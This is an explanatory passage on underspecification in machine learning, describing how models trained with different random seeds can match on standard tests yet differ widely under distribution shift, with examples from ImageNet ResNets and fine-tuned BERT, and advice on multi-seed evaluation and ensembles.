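Accuracies can also differ under distribution shift. Suppose two features always agree in the training data and each predicts the label perfectly. A model that uses only the first feature has the same training loss and test accuracy as one that uses only the second, and the random seed may determine which model training produces. If the second feature is wrong for 30% of cases at a new site, the first model's accuracy stays at 100% while the second's falls to 70%.

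In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on heavily pixelated ones. Tom McCoy and colleagues had reported a more extreme case the year before. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on the standard test was between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

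Later work suggests that seeds matter even less on familiar data than test scores imply. In 2023 Keller Jordan found that most of the variation in test scores between repeated runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from the limited size of the test sets. The networks would differ much less on an unlimited supply of similar images. Choosing the seed with the highest ordinary test score therefore improves performance very little. It also gives no protection under distribution shift, because that score doesn't measure behaviour on shifted data, which does vary between seeds.

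Under shift, other factors can matter more than the seed. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, found gaps between OPT and OLMo2 that were much larger than the variation between training runs. To find out how much the seed matters, a team can train its final configuration with at least five seeds, test each model on labelled cases from the new setting, and report the lowest result as well as the average. If the results vary widely, the team can use an ensemble of the models, which depends less on any one seed but takes more computation. It can also choose the model that does best on the new cases, but it then needs a fresh sample of them to measure that model's accuracy.
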